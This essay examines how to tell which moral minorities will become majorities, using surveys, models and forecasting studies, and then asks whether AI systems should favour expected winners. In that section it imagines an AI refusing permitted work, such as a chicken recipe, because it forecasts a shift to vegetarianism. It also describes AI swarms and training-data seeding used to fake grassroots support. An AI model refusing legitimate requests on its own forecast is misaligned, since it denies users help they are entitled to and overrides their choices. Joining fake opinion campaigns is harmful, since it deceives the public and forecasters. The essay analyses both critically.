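Observers can't reliably judge a cause by whether its beneficiaries speak for themselves. That test does separate women and gay people, who argued on their own behalf, from the campaigners against ages of consent, who claimed to represent people who had not asked them to. But an observer who used it in 1688 would have rejected antislavery, because the four men of Germantown spoke for enslaved people, who had almost no way to address a Quaker meeting. The observer would also have to reject every campaign for animals.

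A more promising difference is how much each cause required of the majority. Same-sex marriage requires nothing of other couples. Most Britons owned no slaves, and in 1833 Parliament paid the owners 20 million pounds in compensation. Temperance, Esperanto and vegetarianism all require ordinary people to give up a daily pleasure or study for years. If this difference matters, vegetarianism's prospects would depend heavily on how good and cheap the substitutes become.

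But someone who already knows the outcomes can always find a pattern like this. Six of the causes are decided, three victories and three defeats. If a coin toss determined whether each cause had some irrelevant trait, that trait would still separate the victories perfectly from the defeats once in 32 times. Anyone who considers thirty such traits should therefore expect about one to fit. The hypothesis that causes do better when they require less of the majority is sensible, and it didn't come from a blind search, but six cases cannot confirm it. It also fits the campaign against ages of consent poorly, because that campaign asked most adults to change nothing in their own lives and still failed completely.

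### Remembered prophets and forgotten cranks

The cases are a biased sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 moral minorities were active in some country in 1850 and that ten eventually prevailed. Historians write about all ten winners, and about ten of the 190 losers because they were colourful or did damage. A reader of these histories will think that half of all moral minorities succeed, when only 5% did. She will also learn that the winners endured ridicule and refused to give up, but not how many of the 180 losers left out of the histories did the same.

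Even the failures in the table are famous. Ralph Waldo Emerson's lecture *New England Reformers* (1844) gives a better idea of the whole field as a contemporary saw it. Alongside abolitionists and temperance societies, he described reformers who wanted everyone to farm, who wanted to abolish money, or who opposed yeast, manure or marriage. Some defended the rights of insects, and others practised phrenology or the water cure. Many were sincere and persistent, but few of their causes are now familiar to anyone except historians.

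Winners also describe the past as leading up to their victory. In his 1808 history of the campaign against the slave trade, Thomas Clarkson pictured earlier critics of slavery as streams flowing into one great river. The Voluntary Action History Society's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013) points out that after 1833 the river split again into streams that went in quite different directions. Clarkson's picture also leaves out efforts that came to nothing, as does some philosophical work on movements. Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, calls progressive social movements wellsprings of moral inquiry and takes her examples from abolitionism to Black Lives Matter. She may well be right about those movements, but a list of movements that people now regard as progressive cannot show how often movements in general discover something true.

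Societies remember a few members of a winning minority as prophets but tend to forget the rest. Psychologists call this social cryptomnesia, in which people know that a change took place but forget how it happened and who brought it about. *How to Place Slavery into British Identity* (Pettigrew, 2014) gives an example from 2013. After a Russian official reportedly dismissed Britain as a small island that nobody listens to, David Cameron, then prime minister, replied with a list of British achievements that included the abolition of slavery. He credited the nation as a whole and did not mention that the abolitionists' main opponents were also British.

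People who approve of women's right to vote and to own property may still dislike feminists, because they have forgotten that feminists demanded those rights. In a 2009 study, Vernet, Vala and colleagues found that making people aware of this forgetting reduced both their hostile sexism and their rejection of feminists.

It also distorts comparisons with the present. In a 1966 Gallup poll, 63% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of Martin Luther King. By 2011, 94% had a favourable one. Someone who compares today's activists with King's reputation in 2011 will find nearly all of them too divisive to succeed, and would have dismissed King in 1966 for the same reason.

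## Telling a future majority from a lasting fringe

Besides early size and consistency, an observer can measure several other signs while a minority is still small. Most have some evidence behind them, but each has also led people to wrong predictions.

### Growth

The simplest sign that a minority view will become the majority view is that it has been gaining support for some time. When Strimling and colleagues forecast American moral opinion, extending past trends gave smaller errors than assuming no change, so opinion has some momentum. But in their forecasts for 2021, past trends accounted for only 11% of the variation between issues in how far opinion moved. That figure is low partly because of sampling error in the polls.

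Sampling error matters even more for a small group. A poll of 1,000 people that puts a view at 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. To tell whether a rise from 5% to 6% was due to chance, a pollster would have to interview about 4,000 people in each poll. Even real growth can stop, as the growth of vegetarianism in Britain apparently did after the early 1990s.

### Young supporters

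Cohort replacement can spread a view that is more common among the young than the old, even if nobody changes their mind.

Suppose that adult life runs from 18 to 78 and that every year's births are equally numerous. One adult in 60 then dies each year and a new adult takes their place. If a share y of the new adults hold the view, a share o of those who die held it, and nobody else changes their mind, support rises each year by

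(y − o)/60.

With y at 40% and o at 10%, support rises by half a percentage point a year, or five points in a decade.

Generational replacement alone cannot raise support for a view above its level among new adults. Suppose 5% of the whole population holds a view, but 12% of new adults do. If support stays at 12% among them and among later generations, it will level off at 12% in the whole population after 60 years. To become a majority, a small minority whose supporters are mostly young therefore still needs either converts or new generations that are each more favourable than the last.

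The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on how much replacement contributed to a past change. American support for same-sex marriage rose by 44 points in the 26 years to 2022. If every new adult had been in favour and everyone who died had been against, replacement would have added 43 points. Its actual contribution must have been much smaller, since many young people were opposed. The sociologist Dawn Baunach analysed surveys from 1988 to 2010 and attributed most of the change in that period to people changing their minds.

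Young people may also hold a view that they will later outgrow. To find out, researchers can follow people born in the same years through later surveys. A 2013 Pew Research Center report did this for the legalization of marijuana. Support among baby boomers, Americans born in the two decades after the Second World War, fell from 47% in 1978 to 17% in 1990, then rose to 50% by 2013. The fall had come more from the mood of the 1980s than from the boomers' age, though an observer in 1990 would have concluded that they had outgrown the idea. Repeated surveys can't completely separate the effects of age, birth year and the time of the survey, because a person's age is the year of the survey minus the year of birth.

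### Conversions in and out

A growing group may be gaining many members and losing almost as many. To see both flows, researchers have to interview the same people more than once or ask them what they used to believe.

Suppose that each year 1% of outsiders take up a view and 10% of its holders abandon it. At 5% support, the view gains 0.95 percentage points a year and loses 0.5, so more people are converting in than out. As it grows, however, it has more holders to lose. If j is the yearly chance that an outsider joins and l is the chance that a holder leaves, support settles at

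j/(j + l),

which is about 9% in this example. For the view to reach a majority by conversion at constant rates, an outsider has to be more likely to join in a given year than a holder is to leave. This is a much harder condition than having more converts than defectors.

Vegetarianism appears to fail this test. In 2014, Faunalytics published a large American survey that found about five former vegetarians or vegans for every current one. The religiously unaffiliated in the United States did far better. Pew found in 2014 that for every person who had been raised unaffiliated and joined a religion, more than four had left their childhood religion and become unaffiliated. The unaffiliated share rose from 23% in 2014 to 29% in 2021, but then stayed near that level through 2024.

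Constant rates are a simplification, because people may become more likely to adopt a view, and less likely to leave it, as it becomes common. This is how conventions tip. A low number of converts relative to leavers is therefore stronger evidence that a view won't become the majority if people adopt it for private reasons than if they would readily adopt it once others did.

### Hidden support and the surprisingly popular answer

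A gap between what people privately think and what they believe others think, like the one among the Saudi men, is a sign that a norm could change, though not that it will.

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) used the same kind of gap, but to find correct answers. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how many others would say yes. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered, so "no" got more votes than people had predicted. The surprisingly popular method selects the answer with more support than predicted, which here is the correct one.

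To see why this can work, suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. People know these two figures but not which case they are in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% say yes. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, even though most people say yes. Prelec and colleagues proved that with ideal respondents the method always selects the answer best supported by the available evidence.

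In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. The method also corrected a bias in the art questions. Most paintings are cheap, so even professionals rarely voted that a painting was worth more than $30,000. The method needed only about a quarter of the votes to call a painting expensive, whereas majority voting needs half.

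Now suppose 35% of people hold a moral view, but people predict, on average, that only 20% do. The opposite view has 65% support, against a prediction of 80%. The method selects the minority view because it is surprisingly popular, meaning that more people hold it than predicted.

The proof doesn't carry over easily to this case, because it assumes that people know how common each answer would be if it were correct. Nobody knows what share of a society would recognise a moral truth, so people have to base their predictions on what they hear. If 35% of the population hold a view but only 20% admit it, others will predict 20%. The view is then surprisingly popular only because the other 15% keep quiet. A racial prejudice that people conceal would pass the test in the same way. On moral questions, the method may therefore detect hidden support without detecting truth.

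Even when used only to detect hidden support, the method is likely to miss very small groups, because people tend to overestimate their size. In a 2022 YouGov survey, Americans typically guessed that about a fifth of adults were transgender, while the true figure was about 1%. If people guess that 12% hold a view that only 5% hold, the method will reject that view, even though some of the 5% may be hiding their support.

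### Arguments, information and deliberation

Trends, age gaps and conversion rates all require past data, and few pollsters ask about views that hardly anyone holds. Argument advantage doesn't require past data, so it can be used to forecast opinion on an issue even if nobody has ever polled the public about it, as Strimling and colleagues point out. In their forecasts for 2021, however, argument advantage explained only 13% of the variation in how far opinion moved, barely more than past trends did.

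Another approach is to ask what people would think if they knew more. In a deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. If a view gains support, the rest of the public might also adopt it after going through the same process.

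Public opinion sometimes does follow a citizens' assembly. In 2017 an Irish Citizens' Assembly of 99 people, chosen to resemble the population, heard evidence on abortion over five weekends. 64% of its members then voted in favour of making abortion legal without restriction as to reason, at least in early pregnancy. The result surprised many politicians, but in a referendum the following year 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The two votes were on different questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The assembly may have influenced the referendum as well as predicted it.

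In September 2019, about 500 American voters spent a weekend near Dallas in a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Among the Republicans there, support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before they could apply to live legally in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Other Republicans did not go through this process, and in 2024 their party campaigned on mass deportation. The poll result would have been badly wrong as a forecast of Republican opinion, although it may have correctly shown what Republicans would think after hearing the other side.

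Enlightened-preference models estimate the same thing from ordinary surveys. Researchers compare well-informed people with poorly informed people of the same sex, income, education, party and so on, then calculate what the whole population would say if everyone were well informed. Suppose half of a population lives in cities and half in the country, and a fifth of each half is well informed. In the cities, 50% of the informed and 40% of the uninformed support a reform. In the country, the figures are 40% and 20%. Actual support is 33%, but it would be 45% if everyone answered as the informed people in their own area do.

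In 1996, the political scientist Larry Bartels applied this method to six American presidential elections. He estimated that incumbents had done almost five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters. The estimate depends on the assumption that well-informed people vote differently because of what they know. They may also be more ambitious, or have different friends, in ways the survey doesn't record.

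Neither method predicts whether the public will become better informed. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter found that Americans knew roughly as much about politics in 1989 as in the 1940s, despite far more schooling. A minority that would win over an informed public could therefore remain small indefinitely.

### Appiah's three signs

In *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah proposed three signs that later generations will condemn a practice. The first is that people have already heard the arguments against it. The second is that its defenders tend to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering moral counterarguments. The third is that its supporters avoid facts that would make them face the harm they take part in.

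He illustrated the signs with slavery, and mentioned Prohibition as a cause that lost its appeal. Applied to the practices that the two movements attacked, the signs give similar results:

| Sign | Slavery, about 1800 | Drinking alcohol, about 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Known arguments | Yes, for over a century | Yes, for decades |
| Appeals to tradition, human nature or necessity | Yes: plantations needed slaves | Yes: drinking was an old custom, and governments needed the tax |
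| Avoidance of the facts | Buyers of sugar and cotton didn't think about how slaves lived | Drinkers and brewers didn't dwell on beaten wives and hungry children |

The signs don't separate drinking from slavery, because people defended both practices on moral grounds. Drinkers appealed to personal liberty. Slaveholders cited the Bible, and in 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun called slavery "a positive good". A defender of the signs could argue that the appeal to liberty keeps drinking from showing the second sign. But if a single moral counterargument is enough to rule a practice out, American slavery stopped qualifying less than thirty years before its abolition, and if it isn't, drinking qualifies too.

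People today also apply the signs to suit their own views. Craig Goodwin noted at the time, in *Future Shame*, that two of Appiah's four candidates for future condemnation were industrial meat production and the abuse of the environment. Among the other writers whose replies are listed in GOOD's *What's the Present-Day Equivalent of Slavery?*, Ezra Klein and Matt Yglesias also chose meat, but Ross Douthat chose abortion. He argued that it fits the signs "pretty neatly", because the arguments against it are well known and its defenders increasingly appeal to social necessity. Supporters of abortion rights would answer that they appeal to a woman's right to control her own body, which is a moral argument.

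Appiah derived his signs from practices that people did come to condemn. Their value for prediction depends on how many practices that are still accepted also show them. The use of money more or less shows them. Thomas More criticised it in *Utopia* in 1516, its defenders say that trade would be impossible without it, and few people who spend it think much about those who have none. Some of the reformers Emerson described in 1844 wanted to abolish money, but their cause has made no progress.

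### How often minorities win

An observer needs to know what share of all moral minorities eventually prevail before she can judge how much any sign should raise her estimate that a particular one will. Nobody has a list of all moral minorities, but long-running surveys give some idea of how often opinion shifts enough for a minority view to become the majority view.

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compiles 10,360 cases in which interviewers put the same question to people in the same country in two different years between 1985 and 2022. The cases cover 72 countries and subjects such as religion, gender roles, trust and democracy. For each case, the paper measures how much the whole distribution of answers changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a yes-or-no question, 0.20 means a change of 20 percentage points.

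| Size of change | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| 0.03 or less | 25% |
| Between 0.03 and 0.10 | 53% |
| From 0.10 to just under 0.20 | 18% |
| 0.20 or more | 4% |

A yes-or-no view would have to move by more than 0.45 to grow from 5% to a majority. On a question with several ordered answers, a smaller movement could be enough, because people might only have to shift to the next answer. The table suggests that changes large enough to turn a minority view into a majority one are rare, though most of the intervals were shorter than the half century that a minority might need.

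In the 1973 General Social Survey, 11% of Americans said that homosexual relations were "not wrong at all", and about 19% wanted to legalize marijuana. By 2018, a majority held each view. Acceptance of extramarital sex started at about 4% and has not grown. Approval of suicide for someone who is tired of living has risen but remains well below half.

A count of such questions would probably overstate how often minorities win, because survey designers ask about subjects already in dispute and rarely about others, such as whether using yeast or manure is immoral. A base rate of 5% may therefore be too high for minority views that nobody has yet asked about.

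### Combining the signs

Bayes' rule shows how much several signs together should change an estimate. The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio, the share of future majorities that show it divided by the share of lasting fringes that do. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 out of 1,000 minorities will become majorities, so the odds for any one of them are 1 to 19. An observer finds that one group has a clear argument advantage. In this example, 80% of future majorities and 20% of lasting fringes have that advantage, so the likelihood ratio is 4. She also finds that the group has hidden support, which 60% of future majorities and 20% of lasting fringes have, so the ratio for that sign is 3. If the two signs are independent within each type of minority, the odds become 1/19 × 4 × 3, or 12 to 19, which is a probability of about 39%.

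The two signs may overlap, however. An argument that sounds fair to nearly everyone may be why many people privately agree, in which case most groups with one sign also have the other. If the two signs together multiply the odds by only 5, the odds become 5 to 19, a probability of about 21%. The table shows both calculations as counts.

| Minorities | Future majorities | Lasting fringes | Chance of winning |
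|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| With the argument advantage | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| With both signs, if independent | 24 | 38 | 39% |
| With both signs, if they overlap | 30 | 114 | 21% |

In both cases the group is still more likely to fail than to win. If only 1% of minorities win, the same signs imply chances of about 11% and 5%. The signs probably often overlap, since steady growth, young supporters and a surplus of converts partly measure the same thing. The likelihood ratios are also guesses. To estimate them, someone would have to measure the signs in a large sample of minorities, including the forgotten ones, and wait several decades to see which ones won.

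### The record of forecasters

Experts using their judgment might combine such signs better than a formula would. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested this in two tournaments. In the first, 86 teams of scientists received 39 months of American data on up to 12 measures, including political polarization, racial bias, support for the two parties and life satisfaction. They forecast the measures for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. The second tournament, six months later, had newer data and 120 teams.

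The organisers compared the forecasts with those from three simple methods: the historical average, a random walk (in which each month's value is the last one plus a random step) and a straight line through past data. In the first tournament, the scientists beat all three on only one of the 12 measures, people's explicit bias about gender and careers. In the second, they beat all three on five. A straight line predicted polarization significantly better than the scientists did. In the first tournament, 802 members of the public also made forecasts. The scientists were more accurate on four measures and no better on the other eight.

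Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, came from several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data. But only one of the top teams in the first tournament was among the winners of the second. The tournaments covered short periods during a pandemic, and measures such as mood on social media have little to do with moral change. The tournaments are therefore weak evidence about forecasts over decades, although there is no obvious reason why longer forecasts should be easier.

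Some researchers hope to detect an approaching tipping point directly. In ecology and climate science, a system close to tipping often takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. The learning model of conventions also behaves this way. Suppose everyone remembers twelve partners and a fashion briefly raises use of the new name by one percentage point. With 20% of the population committed, about 0.3 points of the rise remain after one step and almost none after five. With 24% committed, just below the critical mass, about 0.8 points remain after one step and 0.4 after five. Random fluctuations also last longer, so their variance roughly triples. An observer could therefore track how long a small surge in a practice lasts, as well as how many people follow it.

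In 2017 Demetri Pananos and colleagues reported that signals of this kind had appeared in tweets and internet searches about the measles vaccine before an outbreak at Disneyland in California. Detecting them requires frequent data that reflect people's real views. They would give little warning where people hide their views until the norm breaks, or where a sudden event pushes a society past a tipping point it was not yet near. They also appear only when the change is already close, so they could not be used to identify a future majority decades in advance.

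### Language models as forecasters

An AI system might do better, since language models are trained on a great deal of text about how opinions changed in the past. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (February 2025) reports the encouraging result that models trained on survey answers became markedly better at predicting how different groups would respond, including in survey waves they had not seen. The paper leaves open whether such models can capture changes in opinion over time.

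In October 2026, Saha and colleagues tested six models on their pairs of surveys, asking each model to predict a country's answers to a question in the earlier year and in the later one. In 80% to 87% of the cases where opinion had shifted noticeably, both of a model's predictions were closer to the same one of the two surveys, as if little had changed. The models predicted the direction of change better than its size. For large shifts on family and life priorities, they got the direction right 82% to 94% of the time, but on democracy and social inequality only about half the time. Where opinion had been stable, they predicted a noticeable change in about a third of cases.

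Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found similar problems in four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The study placed 40 countries on a map of values with two axes, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced between 45% and 68% of the distance. Six countries had turned back at some point, and the models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases (six countries for each of four models).

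Most of the 40 countries had moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could often get the direction of change right by assuming that every country drifts that way. To check, Daryani and colleagues shuffled the periods to which each model had assigned a country's changes. If a model's timing was accurate, shuffling should have worsened its match with the surveys. Only Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash passed this check in every version of the analysis. Knowing the general drift helps little in choosing between two minorities, because it doesn't show which of their views is part of the drift. A forecast based on the drift would also have missed the recent fall in American support for same-sex marriage.

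Larger models may not solve the problem quickly. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), Ziems, Held and colleagues had models predict individual Americans' 2019 survey answers from their answers in earlier waves, going back to 1986. More computing power helped, but accuracy improved more slowly than it did on most simulations of opinion surveys and psychological experiments. The largest models they tested had 70 billion parameters, so stronger systems may do better than this trend suggests.

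In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a test closer to the observer's problem. They trained 18 models on texts from nine centuries and made predicting moral change one of the benchmark's three main challenges. But like the surveys in the other studies, these texts record changes that have already happened, and a model's training data may also have described those changes. A stricter test would be to publish a model's forecasts for views that are now rare and compare them with later surveys.

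## Should an AI system follow the minority it expects to win?

An AI system that takes its moral views from its users can help keep those views in place, even if it seems neutral. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which developers train a language model on what people say, people pick up opinions from the model, and developers train the next version on what those people now say. People treat the model's opinions as independent of their own, and developers train the model as if people's opinions were independent of it, so the same opinion gets counted more than once on both sides. A popular view can then become dominant and very hard to dislodge, which the researchers call lock-in.

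In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI adviser estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making her own measurements and also hears from the adviser, which pools everyone's estimates. Let N be the number of participants including the adviser, λ₁ the weight the adviser gives to each person's reported belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the adviser's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Everyone eventually reaches the truth if

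(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1,

and nobody does if the product is greater than 1. If 100 people trust the adviser fully, it has to discount what each of them reports to 1% or less. The proof assumes that nobody notices the loop. It also concerns a quantity with a true value, and some philosophers deny that moral questions have true answers.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in about 840,000 conversations from a website that relayed messages to OpenAI's models. Over a year, the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less varied among people using GPT-4 but more varied among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, variety took a downward turn each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed downwards after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage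 evidence.

If the loop is real, a system that follows today's majority makes it harder for any minority to win, including those that are right. This is the best reason to want an extrapolating system instead. The argument for one goes as follows:

1. Later moral majorities tend to be better than earlier ones.
2. A system can tell which of today's minorities will become the majority.
3. It should therefore give that minority's view extra weight now.

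"Extra weight" could mean a little or a lot. A system that expected vegetarians to win might suggest a lentil dish alongside the roast chicken someone asked for, or it might refuse to help with the chicken.

### Moral progress and its reversals

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell defend the idea of moral progress in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). Their main example is the growing range of people, and later animals, whose interests count. They argue that human beings can develop either an inclusive or an exclusive morality, depending on their circumstances. People who are safe, healthy and reasonably well off can extend concern to strangers. When outsiders seem to bring violence or disease, or to compete for food, people limit their concern to their own group again. Buchanan and Powell therefore see progress as real but fragile, since a demagogue can reverse it by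 persuading people that they are under threat.

Philip Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021) discusses the abolition of slavery, the widening of women's opportunities and the acceptance of same-sex love. Kitcher sees progress as solving problems in the way people live together, not as approaching some final moral truth. He thinks these changes came slowly and largely by luck, because powerful people did not listen to those who complained. He proposes to make progress more reliable through discussion that includes everyone affected and relies on the best available information.

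Neither book supports a rule that whatever comes later is better. In Louisiana, more than 130,000 black men were registered to vote in 1896. In 1904, after the state had adopted a new constitution designed to exclude them, about 1,300 were.

The history of eugenics is an even harder case for the argument, because a minority won. In 1900 few Americans demanded that the state sterilize people it considered unfit. Indiana passed the first sterilization law in 1907, about thirty other states followed, and surgeons eventually sterilized more than 60,000 people. In a 1937 poll by *Fortune* magazine, about two-thirds of Americans approved of sterilizing "mental defectives". Many supporters were scientists and social reformers who thought they were ahead of their time. An AI system that followed the minority it expected to win, and forecast correctly in 1900, would have sided with the eugenicists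 decades before most Americans did.

The advice to follow the expected winner depends on how far ahead the system looks. In 1900, it would have backed sterilization if it looked 37 years ahead and opposed it if it looked 100 years ahead. A defender could answer that the system should have used the longer horizon, since later majorities rejected eugenics. But nobody in 1900 could have known which date to choose, and we don't know today whether the majority of 2100 will be wiser than that of 2060.

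Some minorities win without making things better or worse. In Centola's experiment, committed minorities replaced one arbitrary name with another that was no better. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, treating it as a basic fact that the content of norms is largely arbitrary, since societies with opposite standards can function equally well. That is plausible for how close to stand to a stranger but much less so for slavery, because a society that permits it does not work as well for the enslaved as one that forbids it. Still, if minorities win partly through a process that can install either of two norms, their victories are weaker evidence that the new norms are better.

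### How often the forecast may be wrong

Suppose a system picks a minority and favours its view. Let p be the chance that this minority will really become the majority. Let g be the share of winning minorities whose views improve on the present norm, and f the same share among lasting fringes. The chance that the favoured view is an improvement is

q = pg + (1 − p)f.

If favouring a better view does an amount of good b, and favouring a worse one does an amount of harm h, the policy does more good than harm only when qb is greater than (1 − q)h, which means

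q > h/(b + h).

The next table shows the largest share of picks that can turn out to be lasting fringes before the policy does more harm than good. It assumes that 10% of lasting fringes have a better view than the majority.

| Winning views that are improvements | If harm equals benefit | If harm is twice the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 43% | 19% |
| 70% | 33% | 6% |
| 60% | 20% | None: harmful even with perfect forecasts |

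These limits are hard to meet because winning is rare. The 80% row again assumes that one minority in twenty wins. A system that spots 80% of the future winners can then mistake at most about 3% of the lasting fringes for winners if harm equals benefit, and about 1% if harm is twice the benefit. In the earlier example of an observer with two independent signs, 61% of the groups that showed both signs failed, which is too many for any row of the table. Real forecasters have a weaker record than that invented observer, since teams of social scientists struggled to beat simple statistical rules over a single year.

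Even one person's moral judgments are hard to track. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, such as those from reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or wandering attention. An AI system should adapt to legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones, but both look like a different answer to the same question. When participants' responses were unstable, models trained on their answers became less accurate over time.

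A lower chance of being right would be enough if the benefit were much larger than the harm. When the present norm is as bad as slavery, the benefit of rightly opposing it might be nine times the harm of wrongly opposing it. The favoured view would then need only a 10% chance of being an improvement, and on these figures even a randomly chosen fringe view would qualify. But the system would have to know how bad the present norm was, and it could learn that only by examining the practice. The forecast would hardly matter, and it would not matter at all if g and f were equal, because p would then make no difference to q.

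### Winning later and counting now

A future consensus is sometimes a strong reason to act early. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, made his colleagues wash their hands in chlorinated lime before they examined women in labour, and deaths from childbed fever fell steeply. Most doctors rejected his explanation for years. If one of them had known that the whole profession would later wash its hands, he should have started at once, because doctors tend to agree on such practices after seeing which patients survive.

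A moral majority can form because people are won over by an argument, but also because cheap yarn has made an old custom unprofitable, or because people follow a committed quarter of the population when they benefit from coordinating with it. Only a victory by argument is much evidence that the winning view is right. And if the system knows which argument will convince people in 2070, it can present that argument to people today. Those who accept it won't need a forecast, and if others still disagree after hearing it, the system has a reason to check whether the argument is as good as it seemed.

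The most serious reply is that people suffer while others make up their minds. A system in 1750 that waited for most Britons to oppose slavery would have helped slave traders plan their voyages for another generation or more. But the reason to refuse was what the traders did to the people they transported, which anyone willing to look could have known in 1750. That reason would have been just as good if the abolitionists had lost.

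An AI system that enforces a future majority's view before that majority exists also takes away the chance for people alive now to decide against it. By comparison, a candidate isn't sworn in before the election, even if excellent polls show her winning. Voters can still change their minds, and the losers accept the result partly because they had a chance to prevent it.

A more modest use of forecasts avoids most of these objections. If a system expects later generations to condemn a practice, it has a reason to examine the arguments against that practice more carefully. It would then weigh those arguments on their merits, and a minority expected to lose could earn the same hearing if its case proved strong.

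### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about a norm can affect whether the norm takes hold, because people may react to the forecast. In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, publishing an opinion poll was enough to tip most of the societies that saw one.

Suppose that 10% of a population will adopt a new practice whatever happens, 10% never will, and the other 80% will adopt it if they expect more than half of the population to. Everyone believes a well-known AI system's forecasts. If it forecasts that 10% will adopt the practice, only 10% will, and if it forecasts 90%, 90% will. Because either forecast would be correct, the system could not use accuracy to choose between them, and by publishing one it would in effect choose the norm.

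Social scientists have known about this problem since at least 1954, when Herbert Simon published *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. He proved that if voters respond smoothly to a published forecast, at least one forecast will come true after they react to it. The proof does not rule out several such forecasts, and a norm with a tipping point is likely to have more than one.

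Even if the forecast were kept secret, the system would influence opinion by acting on it. Millions of users would notice which views it favoured, and some would conclude that those views were becoming normal and change their own. Their changed opinions would then enter the training data for the next version and seem to confirm the forecast. An extrapolating system can therefore create the same feedback loop as one that follows the present majority, except that it would entrench its own guess about the future. The forecast could also provoke a backlash, especially if opponents came to see the new norm as something the AI company wanted.

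### Artificial minorities

If AI systems reward minorities that seem to be growing, people will have a reason to fake growth. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe how malicious AI swarms could be used to do this. They define such a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. The agents also adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Platforms have usually caught coordinated fake accounts because the accounts behave too much alike. A swarm could give each account its own slang, face and posting hours. It could also plant the same idea in communities that have little else in common, so that the idea seemed to have support everywhere.

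A few hundred fake accounts could mislead an observer who counts opinions online. Suppose 10,000 people discuss an issue and 500 of them, or 5%, take the minority's side. If someone adds 200 convincing fake supporters a year, the minority's apparent share will rise to 6.9% after one year, 8.7% after two and 10.4% after three. It will have doubled without anyone changing their mind.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to African countries, warns against calling every fake crowd a swarm. The term excludes accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule and invented personas that human operators still largely direct. The distinction helps in studying the technology, but a forecaster has to worry about every kind of fake crowd, because any kind can inflate a count.

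Much of what Schroeder and colleagues describe is projection, which they distinguish from what others have documented. The human-run Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. But a fake minority aimed at a forecasting system doesn't have to persuade anyone. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda already duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that programs collecting training data for language models will pick them up.

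AI agents can also change what people do. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and language-model agents describe an abstract shape in 40 rounds with random partners. After each round, everyone saw their partner's description and how similar it was to their own. When agents made up an eighth of a group, people led, and the shared description tended to be of something like a sitting rabbit. When agents made up a third, they contributed 61% of the words in the final shared description, though the group agreed less well than an all-human one. When they made up three-quarters, the group agreed about as well as an all-human one, but the agents led. The agent-led groups described the shape by listing triangles and squares.

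The researchers also told some agents to stick to their own descriptions, as a committed minority would. When these agents made up a third of the group, they had more influence over the ideas in the final description, but the group's agreement fell by about a tenth. The samples were small, and people rarely have strong feelings about how to describe a shape, but the experiment suggests that artificial participants could help create the trend that a forecaster then reports.

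Interviews with random samples of people are much harder to fake than online activity, but they are slow and rarely cover tiny minorities. Schroeder and colleagues point out that genuine grassroots campaigns also grow in sudden bursts, so filtering out suspicious accounts could remove a real movement just as it was starting. Requiring proof of identity would exclude people who cannot safely give their names, as many gay campaigners could not in the 1950s.

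### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), an American writer on AI, proposed an alternative that does not depend on who will win. He had in mind a future AI far more capable than any person. His first example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

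Yudkowsky extends this to everyone. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these improved wishes agree. The view of someone who condemned footbinding in 1700 could therefore carry great weight if her neighbours would have agreed with her once they understood what it did to their daughters, even if the custom had never ended. A group that was going to win only because others would follow the crowd would get no extra weight for its future victory.

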